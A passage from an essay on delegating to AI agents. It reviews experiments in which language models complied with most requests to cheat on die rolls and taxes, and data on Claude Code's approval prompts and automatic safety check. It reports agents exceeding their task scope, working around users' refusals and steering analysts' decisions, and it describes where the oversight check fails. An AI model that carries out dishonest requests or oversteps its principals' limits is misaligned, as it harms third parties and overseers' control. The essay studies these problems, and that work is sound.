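Participants' choices support the account, but their reported feelings add little evidence for it. In each study, Köbis and colleagues asked about guilt, responsibility and similar feelings but found no clear interpretation of the answers. Their account fits the choices well, but other explanations might too, including the simpler one that people took "maximize profit" as a legitimate aim in a game that paid them for high numbers.

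The researchers expected people who wrote rules to be nearly as honest as those who reported for themselves, because they thought writing a lie as a rule would feel about as bad as telling it. Instead, about 75 per cent of the rule writers were honest, compared with about 95 per cent of those who reported for themselves. Rahwan thinks delegation itself creates a buffer, and compares it to sending a drone into a shop to take something one wouldn't steal in person. It could also matter that people reporting for themselves have to enter a false number each time they lie, up to ten times, while people writing rules decide once for all the rolls. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but it shows that people were less honest when they wrote a full specification, with no gaps for the machine to fill, than when they did the job themselves.

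Köbis and colleagues also predicted that the dial and the training data would lead more people to delegate than the rules would, because both made cheating easier. But about half of each group delegated (104 of 195 with rules, 103 of 201 with training data and 99 of 200 with the dial). The vague dial did not attract more users, although those who used it cheated far more. Nobody could choose between writing rules and setting a dial, so the study does not show whether people abandon a burdensome interface for a vaguer one.

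### Instructions in ordinary language

People who use AI agents today mostly instruct them in sentences, rather than writing rules for each outcome or setting a dial. These sentences can be as exact as a rule or as vague as "maximize profit". In Study 3, 390 participants each reported ten rolls themselves and wrote short instructions for a human agent and an AI agent, in random order. Afterwards they stated which numbers they had meant each agent to report.

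By that measure, about 25 per cent of the instructions asked for cheating, roughly the same as with explicit rules and far below the 84 to 88 per cent with the dial. Köbis and colleagues also had the language model GPT-4 classify the instructions. It classified 26 per cent as asking for cheating, while human raters put the figure at 40 per cent. The raters saw partial cheating in a quarter of the instructions, but the writers admitted to it in only a tenth. The gap may come from ambiguous wording, or from writers who hinted at cheating and then did not admit it. Either way, sentences seem to allow some deniability too, though much less than the dial did.

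This makes it harder to argue that every short instruction is dangerous. The writing box accepted anything of eight characters or more, so participants could have typed "get me the most money" and left the rest to the agent. Some did something like that, but most asked for honest reports. One possible reason is that the dial supplied the words "maximize profit", while people writing in the box had to choose their own. These participants may also have thought more about honesty, because they had watched videos of honest, partly dishonest and fully dishonest reporting before writing, and many had already reported rolls themselves. People in the first two studies, by contrast, had seen only how their interface worked.

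Participants requested more cheating from AI agents than they committed themselves, but they also requested about as much from human agents. The paper's title is therefore a little broader than its results.

Study 4 repeated the exercise with taxes. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then declared their income and paid 35 per cent of it to the Red Cross, a charity most of them supported. They also wrote instructions for a human agent and an AI agent to declare it for them. On average, they intended the AI agent to declare 82.9 per cent of their income and the human agent 85.0 per cent, a statistically reliable but small difference. One participant, quoted by Scientific American, wrote, "Taxes are theft. Report 0 income."

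Everyone in the tax study wrote instructions in ordinary language, so the comparison between rules, training data and a dial rests on die rolls alone. The tax study also shows that people can struggle to specify even a simple task. The agent had only one figure to report, yet Köbis and colleagues excluded 257 of the 993 people they recruited, about a quarter, because their instructions made no sense. Most of these people had misunderstood the task and told the agent to apply the tax or change its rate.

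### Agents that refuse and agents that comply

People can refuse dishonest instructions. To find out how often they do, Köbis and colleagues gave the die-roll instructions to GPT-4 and to 975 people, who acted as agents and earned a bonus for matching what the writer wanted. According to the Institute's summary, human agents complied with 42 per cent of the requests for full cheating and GPT-4 with 93 per cent. In the tax game the figures were 26 and 61 per cent. The difference remained when agents received instructions written for the other kind of agent, so it didn't come from people phrasing their requests differently for machines.

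In later tests, with models available in January 2025, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98 per cent of the requests for full cheating on the die rolls, and Llama 3.3 with 79 per cent. AI companies have replaced these 2023 and 2024 models several times, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. The researchers also tried adding a general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness, a specific reminder that misreporting the die is dishonest, or a flat prohibition on misreporting. They placed each either in the system prompt (the standing instructions an operator gives a model) or at the end of the user's instruction. The prohibition at the end of the user's instruction worked best and was the only addition that led all four models to refuse more often than they complied in the die-roll task.

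This suggests that banning a particular act limits an agent better than appealing to good values. Such a ban does little to stop a principal who wants to cheat, because she won't write it herself. An employer or software company would have to add it, and Köbis and colleagues doubt that anyone could do so task by task on a large scale. Human staff can also refuse, a protection that no specification replaces. If the owner of the boiler firm asks an employee to tell customers that sound boilers are unsafe, the employee may say no. Human agents in these experiments often refused dishonest requests, even though it cost them money.

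People can also get dishonesty from an agent without instructing it, by choosing one that is already dishonest. In a supplementary experiment, Köbis and colleagues let participants pick agents after seeing their past die-roll reports. Participants preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest one if it was a machine. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) recounts a similar result between people. In a giving game run by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, principals tended to choose the agents who would give away the least. But the 2022 study itself found that delegating to artificial agents led to more cooperation when a group faced a shared risk. The effect of delegation on conduct therefore appears to depend on the task as well as the interface.

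### Follow-up experiments

In *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation*, Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues argue that the original comparison can't establish why people cheated more with the dial, because writing six rules, choosing one of three datasets and turning a dial differ in many ways besides explicitness. They kept the dial and let some of their 788 participants preview the numbers the program would report at each position for an example set of rolls. Separately, they labelled the ends of the dial "maximize honesty" and "maximize cheating" for some participants, instead of "accuracy" and "profit".

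The preview made no detectable difference to the settings people chose. On a scale from one (full accuracy) to seven (full profit), the average was 4.28 with the preview and 4.09 without it. People with the preview did use it, trying about seven and a half positions before deciding, compared with fewer than three for people without it. The labels mattered a good deal, with an average setting of 4.80 for the neutral labels and 3.56 for the moral ones. The most common choice was seven with the neutral labels (31 per cent) and one with the moral labels (30 per cent), although 20 per cent of people with the moral labels still chose seven, which was labelled "maximize cheating".

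Participants with the preview could see the false numbers and chose them as readily as the others, which is evidence against the idea that people cheat with a dial because they don't know what it will do. Having to choose something called cheating seems to have restrained people. This matters for the owner who approves instructions already written for her. Reading them tells her what the agent will do, but if they include something dishonest, such as a misleading message to customers, knowing that may restrain her much less than having to call it dishonest.

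The relabelled dial still produced far less honesty than explicit rules did in the original studies, where about 75 per cent stayed honest. The comparison is rough because the samples differed and only one of the dial's seven positions was honest. The gap could still partly reflect a separate effect of writing the dishonest instruction oneself, which Engelmann and colleagues did not test.

Their experiment is also the nearest thing to a replication of the original dial result. With neutral labels, 11 per cent of participants set the dial to full accuracy, close to the 15 per cent that Köbis and colleagues found. But the experiment came from the same institute and involved two of the original researchers, so it isn't independent confirmation.

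Two papers from 2026 build on the finding without repeating the experiment. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, a review, predicts that dishonesty will increase as people delegate more, especially since AI systems tend to please their users by complying with requests. It calls for research on ways to counter this in an agent's design or while it runs. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* models what happens when people can choose moral AI agents to act for them. Such agents may increase cooperation at first, then make cooperative people rarer, and so reduce the demand for moral agents. The model assumes that delegating doesn't change how much a person minds behaving badly, so it neither supports nor undermines Köbis and colleagues' explanation.

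### Explicitness and effort

The interfaces in the die-roll studies differed in effort as well as explicitness. Reporting for oneself took ten entries, writing rules took six, and choosing a dataset or setting the dial took one choice. Honesty fell in the same order. The results are therefore also consistent with the view that effort itself protects people, because the researchers did not vary effort separately. They asked participants at the end how much effort the task had required, but those answers can't show that effort caused the differences in honesty.

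The written instructions are evidence against that reading. Participants could write one in a few words, with less work than writing six rules, and people were about as honest with written instructions as with rules. In the follow-up, changing two labels moved people towards honesty without adding any work. A better test would compare a long, tedious interface that never mentions false numbers with a single button marked "report six every time". If people stayed honest with the button and cheated with the tedious interface, their honesty would come from explicitness rather than effort. The experiments bear mainly on one premise of the argument for specification, that having to state a goal makes a person think it through, and they test only the moral side of that premise.

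It was also unusually clear in these experiments what counted as dishonest. Everyone knew that the honest report was the number on the die, so a vague instruction gave people cover for something they already knew to be wrong. Most gaps in a specification are different. The owner who forgets about welcome messages isn't hiding anything, and making her write more explicitly would help only if it reminded her that the messages exist. The stakes were at most 25 cents, and larger sums might tempt more people or make them more careful. Köbis and colleagues add that their tasks had no teams, no history between the people involved and no chance to collude, and that moral behaviour may vary between cultures.

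Explicit instructions restrained the principal and protected other people, such as the researchers paying the bonuses. By Chin and colleagues' definition, a participant who set the dial to "maximize profit" had plenty of control, because she wanted money and reliably got it. But she could avoid responsibility, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition requires someone to accept. Rahwan points out that one can't tell from a log of the instruction "maximize my profit" whether the user meant it innocently. A written rule to report six for every roll leaves no such doubt. Köbis therefore wants limits on vague, goal-only instructions in sensitive fields such as finance, health care and law enforcement.

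The owner of the boiler firm might tell her agent to win back as many lapsed customers as it can. If the agent then writes to a retired couple that their boiler has failed an inspection that never took place, she can say that she didn't ask for that, and she may believe it. If she had been required to state what the agent may tell customers about safety, she would have had to permit the lie or forbid it. The die-roll results suggest that some owners would still permit it, though probably fewer than would benefit from such lies if they were never asked.

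## Approval prompts in coding agents

Participants in the die-roll studies wrote their instructions once and never had to watch an agent work. People who use AI agents in their jobs have a different burden, which is responding to approval prompts. The most detailed figures on how they deal with these prompts come from Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude Code. Claude Code is a coding agent, an AI agent that writes, changes and runs software on the user's computer. One job can take dozens or hundreds of commands, and the user may have to allow each one.

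### From asking every time to an automatic check

Claude Code used to ask for approval by default before it changed a file or ran a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the post that introduced an alternative in March 2026, describes this default as "purposefully conservative". But the default kept users from leaving a large task to run unattended.

Users already had two ways to avoid the prompts. They could run the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where it can do little damage, but a sandbox takes work to set up and interferes with tasks that need network access. Or they could turn off every prompt with an option whose name includes the word "dangerously". Anthropic recommends that option only for isolated environments.

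The alternative, called auto mode, has a second AI model review actions in the user's place. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without this review, because the user can check and undo the edits later. The second model reviews actions that could do more harm and blocks those it judges destructive or beyond what the user asked for. The agent then looks for a safer way to do the job, but after repeated blocks it has to ask the user.

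In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from the 14th. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it was the starting mode on every plan by 12 November, except in sessions launched by other programs and in a configuration that meets American health-privacy rules. Anthropic's documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, still recommends manual approval for sensitive work and unfamiliar code. Within eight months of the launch, manual approval had gone from the default for every user to a mode that most users have to select.

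### What a high approval rate can show

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users approved 93 per cent of prompts, and the August announcement reports 97 per cent. Neither post gives the period or the sample behind its figure. The rise may be because users became less careful, or because the people still answering prompts in August differed from those who had moved to auto mode.

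Anthropic takes the August figure as a sign that many users approve by reflex, but grants that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. If they do, careful users would approve nearly everything too. If one prompt in a thousand would let something harmful through, a reviewer who never made a mistake would approve 99.9 per cent of prompts, and users who approve 97 per cent would be refusing about thirty times as many commands as necessary.

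Approving a prompt without reading it can also be sensible. Suppose that reading a prompt carefully takes ten seconds and a developer's time costs $60 an hour, so each reading costs about 17 cents. If one prompt in a thousand is harmful and reading always catches it, reading is worthwhile only when a harmful prompt would do more than about $170 of damage on average. A developer working on a copy of her files has much less than that to lose, so she may as well approve without reading. If the agent can reach a database of customer orders, she has far more to lose and should read every prompt.

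Many users have reduced the number of prompts they see. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves some kinds of command in advance, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Five per cent allowed any command, and another 43 per cent had rules that were almost as broad. These two figures add up to nearly 49.5 per cent, which suggests that they are also shares of all active users. If so, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one with hardly any limit.

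The announcement also reports that 62 per cent of users had either turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for a command, so the figure combines a sweeping choice with a small one. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off. Anthropic does not say how many of those ran in isolated environments, where it considers turning prompts off acceptable.

### A dangerous command among routine ones

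An approval rate can't show whether people would notice a harmful command, so Anthropic tested this directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

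Testers refused the command 143 times (13.6 per cent), while the automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the remaining cells of this table can be calculated from the totals.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Testers refused only six commands that had got past the check, so their refusals added almost nothing to it. About one command in ten got past both the check and the testers.

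Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. This decline, usually called approval fatigue, is the smaller part of the failure. Even early in a session, before its prompts had tired them, about 83 per cent of testers approved the dangerous command. They may have brought a habit of approving prompts from their ordinary work, not understood the command, or not cared what happened to a test machine.

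Fatigue may not explain the whole decline either. Anthropic does not say whether it assigned the timing of the dangerous prompt at random. If it did not, testers who clicked quickly would have been more likely to reach fifty prompts, and some of the decline could reflect their haste rather than fatigue.

The staged setting probably lowered the refusal rate. The testers had no files or customers of their own to lose, and they had been hired to finish a coding task, so they had a reason to keep it moving. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual. The 13.6 per cent figure is therefore strong evidence that prompts can fail badly, and weaker evidence of how often developers approve dangerous commands on their own machines.

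The test also compared the check with people clicking through prompts, not with people who set out to review each one. In a March post, Anthropic acknowledged that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. The check had missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped what an employee wanted, although it wrongly blocked only 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions. The August post also advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

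Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, comparable to deleting rows from a company's live database, appeared in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of the auto mode sessions.

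This comparison is less convincing than the experiment. Users choose their own mode, and Anthropic recommends manual approval for sensitive work, so the manual sessions may have included riskier jobs. The percentages also depend on what the safety systems flagged. If they flagged auto mode sessions more often for minor problems, the share of those sessions with serious harm would be lower.

Anthropic sells the product, and fewer interruptions make it more useful. In his weblog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that constant confirmation doesn't lead to safe behaviour, but pointed out that the check would still have let 11 per cent of the dangerous commands through. He also asked for more independent confirmation of the company's separate claim that the mode resists attacks by outsiders.

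### Evidence from outside the company

Nobody outside Anthropic appears to have repeated the planted-command test, but several groups have asked users how they handle permission requests. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after noticing that the agent kept asking for similar ones.

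In a user study in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read approval prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. The sample doesn't represent users in general, and participants' accounts of their own behavior probably overstate how carefully they read prompts.

People do vary their attention with the risk, however. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6 per cent said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6 per cent at requests they didn't expect. This fits the calculation above. It also makes the testers' result more troubling, because clearly dangerous commands are the kind people say they check more carefully.

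Participants in a preregistered experiment were much more vigilant, though under different conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The agent proposed 18 actions. The assigned tasks required 11 of them, and the other seven went beyond the tasks, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of the unrequested ones on average and allowed 94 per cent of the required ones.

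That is more than four times the testers' rate, even though the participants had no technical training. The experiments differ in too many ways to identify the cause, but each difference would have helped Yan's participants. Yan's prompts described in plain language what would happen, including the amount, the recipient or the data involved. There were only 18 of them, and more than a third should have been refused, so participants soon had reason to expect trouble. Prompts in a coding agent are numerous and mostly harmless, and they often show a line of code.

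Even when prompts used plain language, people judged some actions more accurately than others. Participants asked to approve each action allowed a needless phone call to the airport 88 per cent of the time, but a public post announcing that the user was travelling only 21 per cent of the time. Many may have seen the call as considerate. Whether it was overreach depends on what the user wanted, and participants in a simulation had no real wishes about it.

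### Reviewers who see more agent-written code

If people check approval requests less carefully over hours, they might also do so over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) uses evidence from pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that someone reviews before they take effect. The reviewers check finished work instead of allowing an action in advance, and hardly any of the code came from Claude Code. But the studies share the question of whether people look less closely as an agent's requests become familiar.

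Yu and colleagues studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people over about seven months of 2025. Each person had reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, approvals rose from 30.1 to 36.8 per cent of reviews, and requests for changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 per cent. About half of the reviewers became more approving and 28 per cent less so. When the researchers ordered all reviews by how many each reviewer had already done, comments on particular lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth to 0.79 in the last.

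Improvements in the agents could also explain the rise in approvals. Companies updated the agents during the period, and Yu and colleagues have no direct measure of code quality, but they offer several checks against this explanation. The proposed changes stayed about the same size, so later approvals were not for smaller jobs. Approvals of human-written changes in the same projects fell while approvals of agents' changes rose, so reviewers did not become more lenient in general. A reviewer's own experience also predicted approval better than the date did.

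These checks don't rule out the rival explanation that the agents improved. Better agents would also raise approvals for agents' code alone, even among changes of the same size. Each reviewer gains experience as time passes, so a statistical model has trouble separating the effect of experience from the effect of date. Yu and colleagues put most weight on the falling number of comments, arguing that justified trust would lead people to approve more while inspecting as closely as before. But the number of comments depends on the faults reviewers find as well as the effort they spend, so a reviewer who finds fewer faults will comment less however closely she looks.

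The median wait for a review also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Yu and colleagues think the reviewers had a growing backlog, which would give them a reason other than habit to hurry. A later study, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), likewise found that reviewers' behavior changed, but it did not find the expected decline in the language of their reviews. People probably do become more permissive reviewers of agents' code with experience, but it is uncertain how much of that is carelessness.

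### Effort without a decision

Approval prompts are a hard case for the view that effort keeps people in charge, because a tester can click "allow" 50 times without deciding anything. Someone who writes their own specification has to decide at least some of what it says.

By the time an approval prompt appears, the agent has usually made the important decision the user left open, which is how to do the job, and it asks permission for only one step. To judge that step, the user has to work out what the command will do and how that serves her goal, often with little help from the prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports concerning agents and users' files, and found that the way people reviewed actions played a part in 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt told them too little, sometimes because it showed a command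 but not its effect on the files. The counts don't measure how common such trouble is, because reports of trouble leave out sessions that went well.

An agent can learn almost as little from a refusal as a user learns from a prompt. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a user who had refused several requests while an agent was fixing a fault. After a while the agent stopped asking and continued another way, and he couldn't tell whether it was still respecting what he had meant. Agents normally look for another way after a refusal, and often the user wants them to. But the user may have refused because the command was too risky or because the whole approach was wrong, and the button doesn't distinguish between these reasons. A written instruction such as "don't do anything that needs my password" would make the reason clear.

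Permission can also cover more than the principal wanted. Another interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project. The agent changed others too, without exceeding its permissions. He could not have learned from any prompt about workspace access that the agent would go beyond the task.

So a product can remove most approval prompts without removing many decisions, if something else conveys the principal's wishes. In auto mode, what the user has written largely does this. Anthropic explains that the second model treats whatever the agent chose as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of the code, and the agent starts deleting copies on a shared server. The check should block this, because the deletion is permanent and the user may have meant only the copies on her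 own machine.

The same reliance on the user's words explains most of the misses that Anthropic examined among the 52 real cases. The check usually recognised that the action was dangerous but treated something the user had said as permission for it. Instructions therefore matter more when there are fewer prompts, since a vague request gives the check less information. A user who writes a one-sentence request can no longer rely on prompts to catch mistakes.

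Some experienced users choose which actions they still want to see. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about satisfied customers, reports that Claude Code now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the old default, and describes exceptions that customers made. An engineer at the vehicle company Nuro returns to manual approval when the agent comments on other teams' work. A manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people, and an engineer at Gusto checks each action manually when the agent touches live systems.

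These exceptions resemble the boiler firm owner's one-line rule about money, deletions and customers. Each engineer decided which kinds of consequence should prompt him, and the few prompts that remain are more likely to get his attention. But Anthropic picked these customers, and all of them knew enough to say which consequences mattered.

### Why users reject plans more often than commands

Claude Code can also present a plan before it changes anything. According to the August announcement, users reject 39 per cent of plans but only 3 per cent of individual approval requests. This difference may mean that people judge goals better than commands, but the rejection rates alone don't establish this.

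Users rejected 39 per cent of plans but only 3 per cent of commands. Rejecting either takes some view of what one wanted, so users made a decision at least that often. For the other 97 per cent of commands, the user may have thought hard or not at all. By this measure, plans engage people more often, even if some of the rejections were mistakes.

The 39 per cent rejection rate for plans does not show that people judge plans better, because plans may be wrong more often. A plan for a loosely described task contains many guesses about what the user wants, while a command that lists the files in a folder contains almost none. If four in ten plans needed changing, that rejection rate would be unremarkable.

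Presentation may matter too. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that plans and previews of file changes give users the most information, while single-line commands, the most common kind of prompt, give the least. Users also see far fewer plans than commands, and some request plans because they intend to examine them. Rejecting a plan disrupts little because no work has begun, and the user may only want a small change, such as using a different database. Refusing a command in the middle of a task can stop the work.

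Researchers could separate these explanations by planting a known fault in some plans, as Anthropic did with commands, and checking whether users reject the faulty plans more often than the sound ones. In an experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, questions about a plan's assumptions reduced overreliance on the AI's draft, which suggests that showing people a plan is not always enough.

Yan tested another way of making decisions in advance. One group of 35 participants set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the agent acted. They then approved 66.8 per cent of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3 per cent among people who were asked about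 every action. Overall, the share of overreach blocked was about 20 percentage points lower with standing rules than with approval of each action.

The comparison of approval rates has weaknesses. Yan recruited extra participants towards the end only for the group that set rules, and its members saw a prompt only where they had chosen "ask". Still, they approved each of the seven actions more often than the other groups did, perhaps because setting the rules made them feel they had already taken care of the matter. All three groups reported a high sense of control, including the one that stopped the fewest actions.

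The evidence is not encouraging on whether people do better with a concrete proposal in front of them than with rules about kinds of consequence. The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент*, a Russian-language news report, describes an experiment that Anthropic published in October 2026. Fifty professional data analysts used Claude Code to advise a fictional farming cooperative on whether to expand a programme. They made four choices, each between two defensible methods, such as measuring productivity by harvest per hectare or by harvest per unit of cost. A secret coin toss decided which method the agent would favour, and the agent was not allowed to mislead the analysts.

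The analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86 per cent of the time, when about half would have done so without its influence. Among those who had already stated a view that the agent then opposed, 60 per cent changed their minds. When explaining their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15 per cent mentioned their source. Anthropic's researchers had deliberately made the agent's preferences stronger than usual, and analysts who worked with it were faster and made fewer serious errors. But the analysts were trained to settle these questions of method, and they did not have to answer a long series of prompts that could tire them. The 61 per cent of plans that Claude Code's users accept may include many that they would have drawn up differently.

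## The argument that heavy specification drives people to open-ended mandates

Users of Claude Code who grew tired of approval prompts could turn them off, and many did. The opposing view in the dispute about control holds that people escape the work of specifying in much the same way. When it takes too long to tell an agent exactly what it may do, they give it a goal in one sentence and leave the rest to the agent. The argument has five premises:

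1. The specification burden grows with the task.
2. People weigh the burden against the benefit they expect from it.
3. An open-ended mandate is available and takes almost no effort.
4. The risk of an open-ended mandate is hard to see at the moment of choosing.
5. A lighter burden would bring people back to scoped delegation.

Suppose the owner of the boiler firm requires her office assistant to fill in a ten-page form before he gives an agent any job. If the argument is right, he will soon paste the same text into every form or switch to an agent that doesn't require one, and the firm will have less control than a half-page form would have given it. Shortening the form to half a page at that point might not get him to use it properly, because he may be used to working without one. There is less evidence on whether people go back to writing specifications than on why they stop.

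### Burdensome rules in computer security

Computer security researchers have studied a similar choice for fifty years, mostly with passwords and access rights. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight principles for protecting information on shared computers. One of them, least privilege, gives every program and user only the access the job requires. Another, psychological acceptability, requires a protection mechanism to be so easy to use that people routinely apply it correctly. The mechanism should also match the user's own idea of what he wants to protect. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that he will make errors if he has to translate that idea into "a radically different specification language". The boiler firm's owner thinks "don't pester my customers". If the new system offers her only a list of technical permissions, she has to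 work out which of them would let an agent send a message.

Least privilege conflicts with ease of use because someone has to write a separate grant for every job. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026), companies settled for giving employees access by role because nobody could reset each person's access for every task. An accountant who needs one customer's file on Tuesday may therefore be able to open every customer's file all year. The paper mentions this as background, without documenting it, but it is what the argument predicts will happen when narrow limits take too much work to write.

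Saltzer and Schroeder did not oppose every obstacle. Their glossary defines a "prescript" as a rule that someone must follow before getting access to something, which gives a person a chance to judge whether the access is needed. For example, a form might require a reason before it opens a salary file.

Microsoft deliberately annoyed users of Windows Vista, released to consumers in 2007. On earlier versions of Windows, most people had administrator rights, which allow changes to any part of the computer, and most programs needed those rights. Any program a person opened therefore had something close to an open-ended mandate. Vista's User Account Control (UAC) made people work as standard users and prompted them when they tried to install a program, according to a news report on the funsec mailing list (2008). David Cross, who had managed the group that designed UAC, told a conference in 2008,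 "The reason we put UAC into the platform was to annoy users." According to CRN's *Microsoft Exec* (2008), Microsoft wanted people to stop working as administrators and software companies to stop writing programs that required administrator rights.

The technology site HotHardware's *Microsoft* (2008) said that many users had responded by searching for ways to switch the prompts off. Cross disputed this. He told an audience that included CRN's reporter that, in Microsoft's internal research, 88 per cent of Vista users kept the control on and 66 per cent of sessions had no prompts. By those figures, about one user in eight had turned it off, roughly half the share of Claude Code's interactive sessions that start with prompts off, although Microsoft counted users and Anthropic counted sessions. The number of prompts may explain the difference, since most Vista sessions had none and a single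 job for a coding agent can produce dozens. But Microsoft's figures came from a manager defending the product, and people who leave prompts on don't necessarily read them.

Windows 7, released in 2009, kept the control but made it less intrusive. It had four settings, while Vista's control panel had offered only on and off. By default, people no longer saw a prompt when they changed Windows' own settings themselves, but still saw one when a program tried to make changes.

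*The Compliance Budget* (Beautement, Sasse and Wonham, 2008) reports on interviews with 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. Their decisions depended mainly on the burdens and benefits they expected for themselves. They complied up to a point, after which their compliance declined, as if each of them had a limited budget of effort to spend on security. *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, a set of slides presenting the research, adds that the perceived burden matters more than the measurable one and builds up from task to task. So an employee might fill in a ten-minute form at nine in the morning but refuse the same form at four in the afternoon. The interviews are evidence of how people explain their decisions, but they don't measure the size of the budget. *Comply or die is dead*, a later analysis of interviews with 126 employees,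 again found that people's reasons for breaking policies centred on a perceived conflict between security and productive work.

Ignoring security advice may be rational. Herley (2009) argued in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* that everyone who follows the advice spends effort on it every day, while only a few people become victims. Suppose an attack catches 1 per cent of users a year and each victim loses ten hours. The average loss is six minutes a year per user, so advice that takes more than 0.98 seconds a day to follow uses more time than the attack does.

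Herley applied the same reasoning to real advice. He estimated that the typical user had about 25 online accounts and 6.5 passwords. Using a different password for every account would have nearly quadrupled the number to remember, and helped mainly when a criminal stole a password from one site and tried it on another. PayPal's fraud losses came to about 13 cents a year for each active user, roughly what someone earns in a minute at the American minimum wage. Banks also refunded nearly all the money that criminals took, so most customers had little of their own to lose.

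Herley's users weighed effort against benefit, as the argument says people do, but he thinks they got the answer about right. If people who give agents open-ended mandates judge equally well, they are giving up some control for time they value more, and it is hard to call that a mistake. The argument therefore holds only if they underrate the risk or leave out losses that fall on other people. Herley's calculation also assumes modest losses that someone else refunds, but no bank would refund a firm whose agent deleted its only customer list.

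### The same choice with an AI agent

Each service that an agent connects to adds tools, which are operations the agent can call, such as sending an invoice or deleting a contact. When Yan prepared the experiment on standing rules, the collection had 538 tools from 36 sources, or about 15 each. At that rate, an owner who connected an agent to five services would have about 75 tools to consider, many with names that don't reveal what they do. The agent may also discover new tools while it works, so a list she wrote beforehand can go out of date.

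The burden grows much more slowly if she names consequences instead of tools. "Don't spend money" covers all 75 at once, and the owner's one-line rule about money, deletions and customers would be the same length for a month-long job. Larger tasks therefore make specification much heavier for someone who tries to list everything, but not necessarily for someone who knows which few things matter.

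Most agents don't offer a convenient middle way. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) surveyed 21 papers and open-source systems and then examined five commercial agents. In the commercial agents, the only alternative to constant permission requests tended to be checks by an AI model, which users could not always control. Claude Code also lets users write their own rules for kinds of command. But anyone who instructs an agent in ordinary language can still type one vague sentence, whatever else the product provides.

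It is hard to tell from the result whether that sentence is risky. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) gave coding agents instructions for running software systems, leaving out details that mattered. The agents tended to act anyway, largely regardless of how much damage a mistake could do. On shared systems, such as those that release software or direct network traffic, they went beyond the proper scope in 60 to 77 per cent of cases. The study used deliberately vague instructions, so these rates don't apply to ordinary requests. But when an agent goes ahead without asking, the user gets no sign that her instructions were incomplete.

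Success with open-ended mandates can mislead a user. If such a mandate goes badly wrong one time in twenty, she has a 60 per cent chance of getting through ten of them without a disaster, and she may then take those ten as evidence that vague instructions work. Salerno and colleagues found that software practitioners adjusted how closely they watched an agent according to how risky the task felt, how much they trusted the agent, how much time they had and how tired they were. A run of good luck would make tasks feel less risky and increase trust in the agent.

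People can also overrate the risk. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* cites research in which people became less willing to rely on an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it did better than humans. An owner whose first agent lost a customer's address may go back to doing everything herself.

### The choice in minutes

Suppose a task would take the owner 60 minutes to do by hand and 40 minutes to specify properly for an agent. An open-ended mandate takes her almost no time to write, but it carries an expected loss of 30 minutes, for example from a one-in-twenty chance of a mistake that takes ten hours to repair. For simplicity, assume for now that the agent makes no mistakes when she specifies the task properly.

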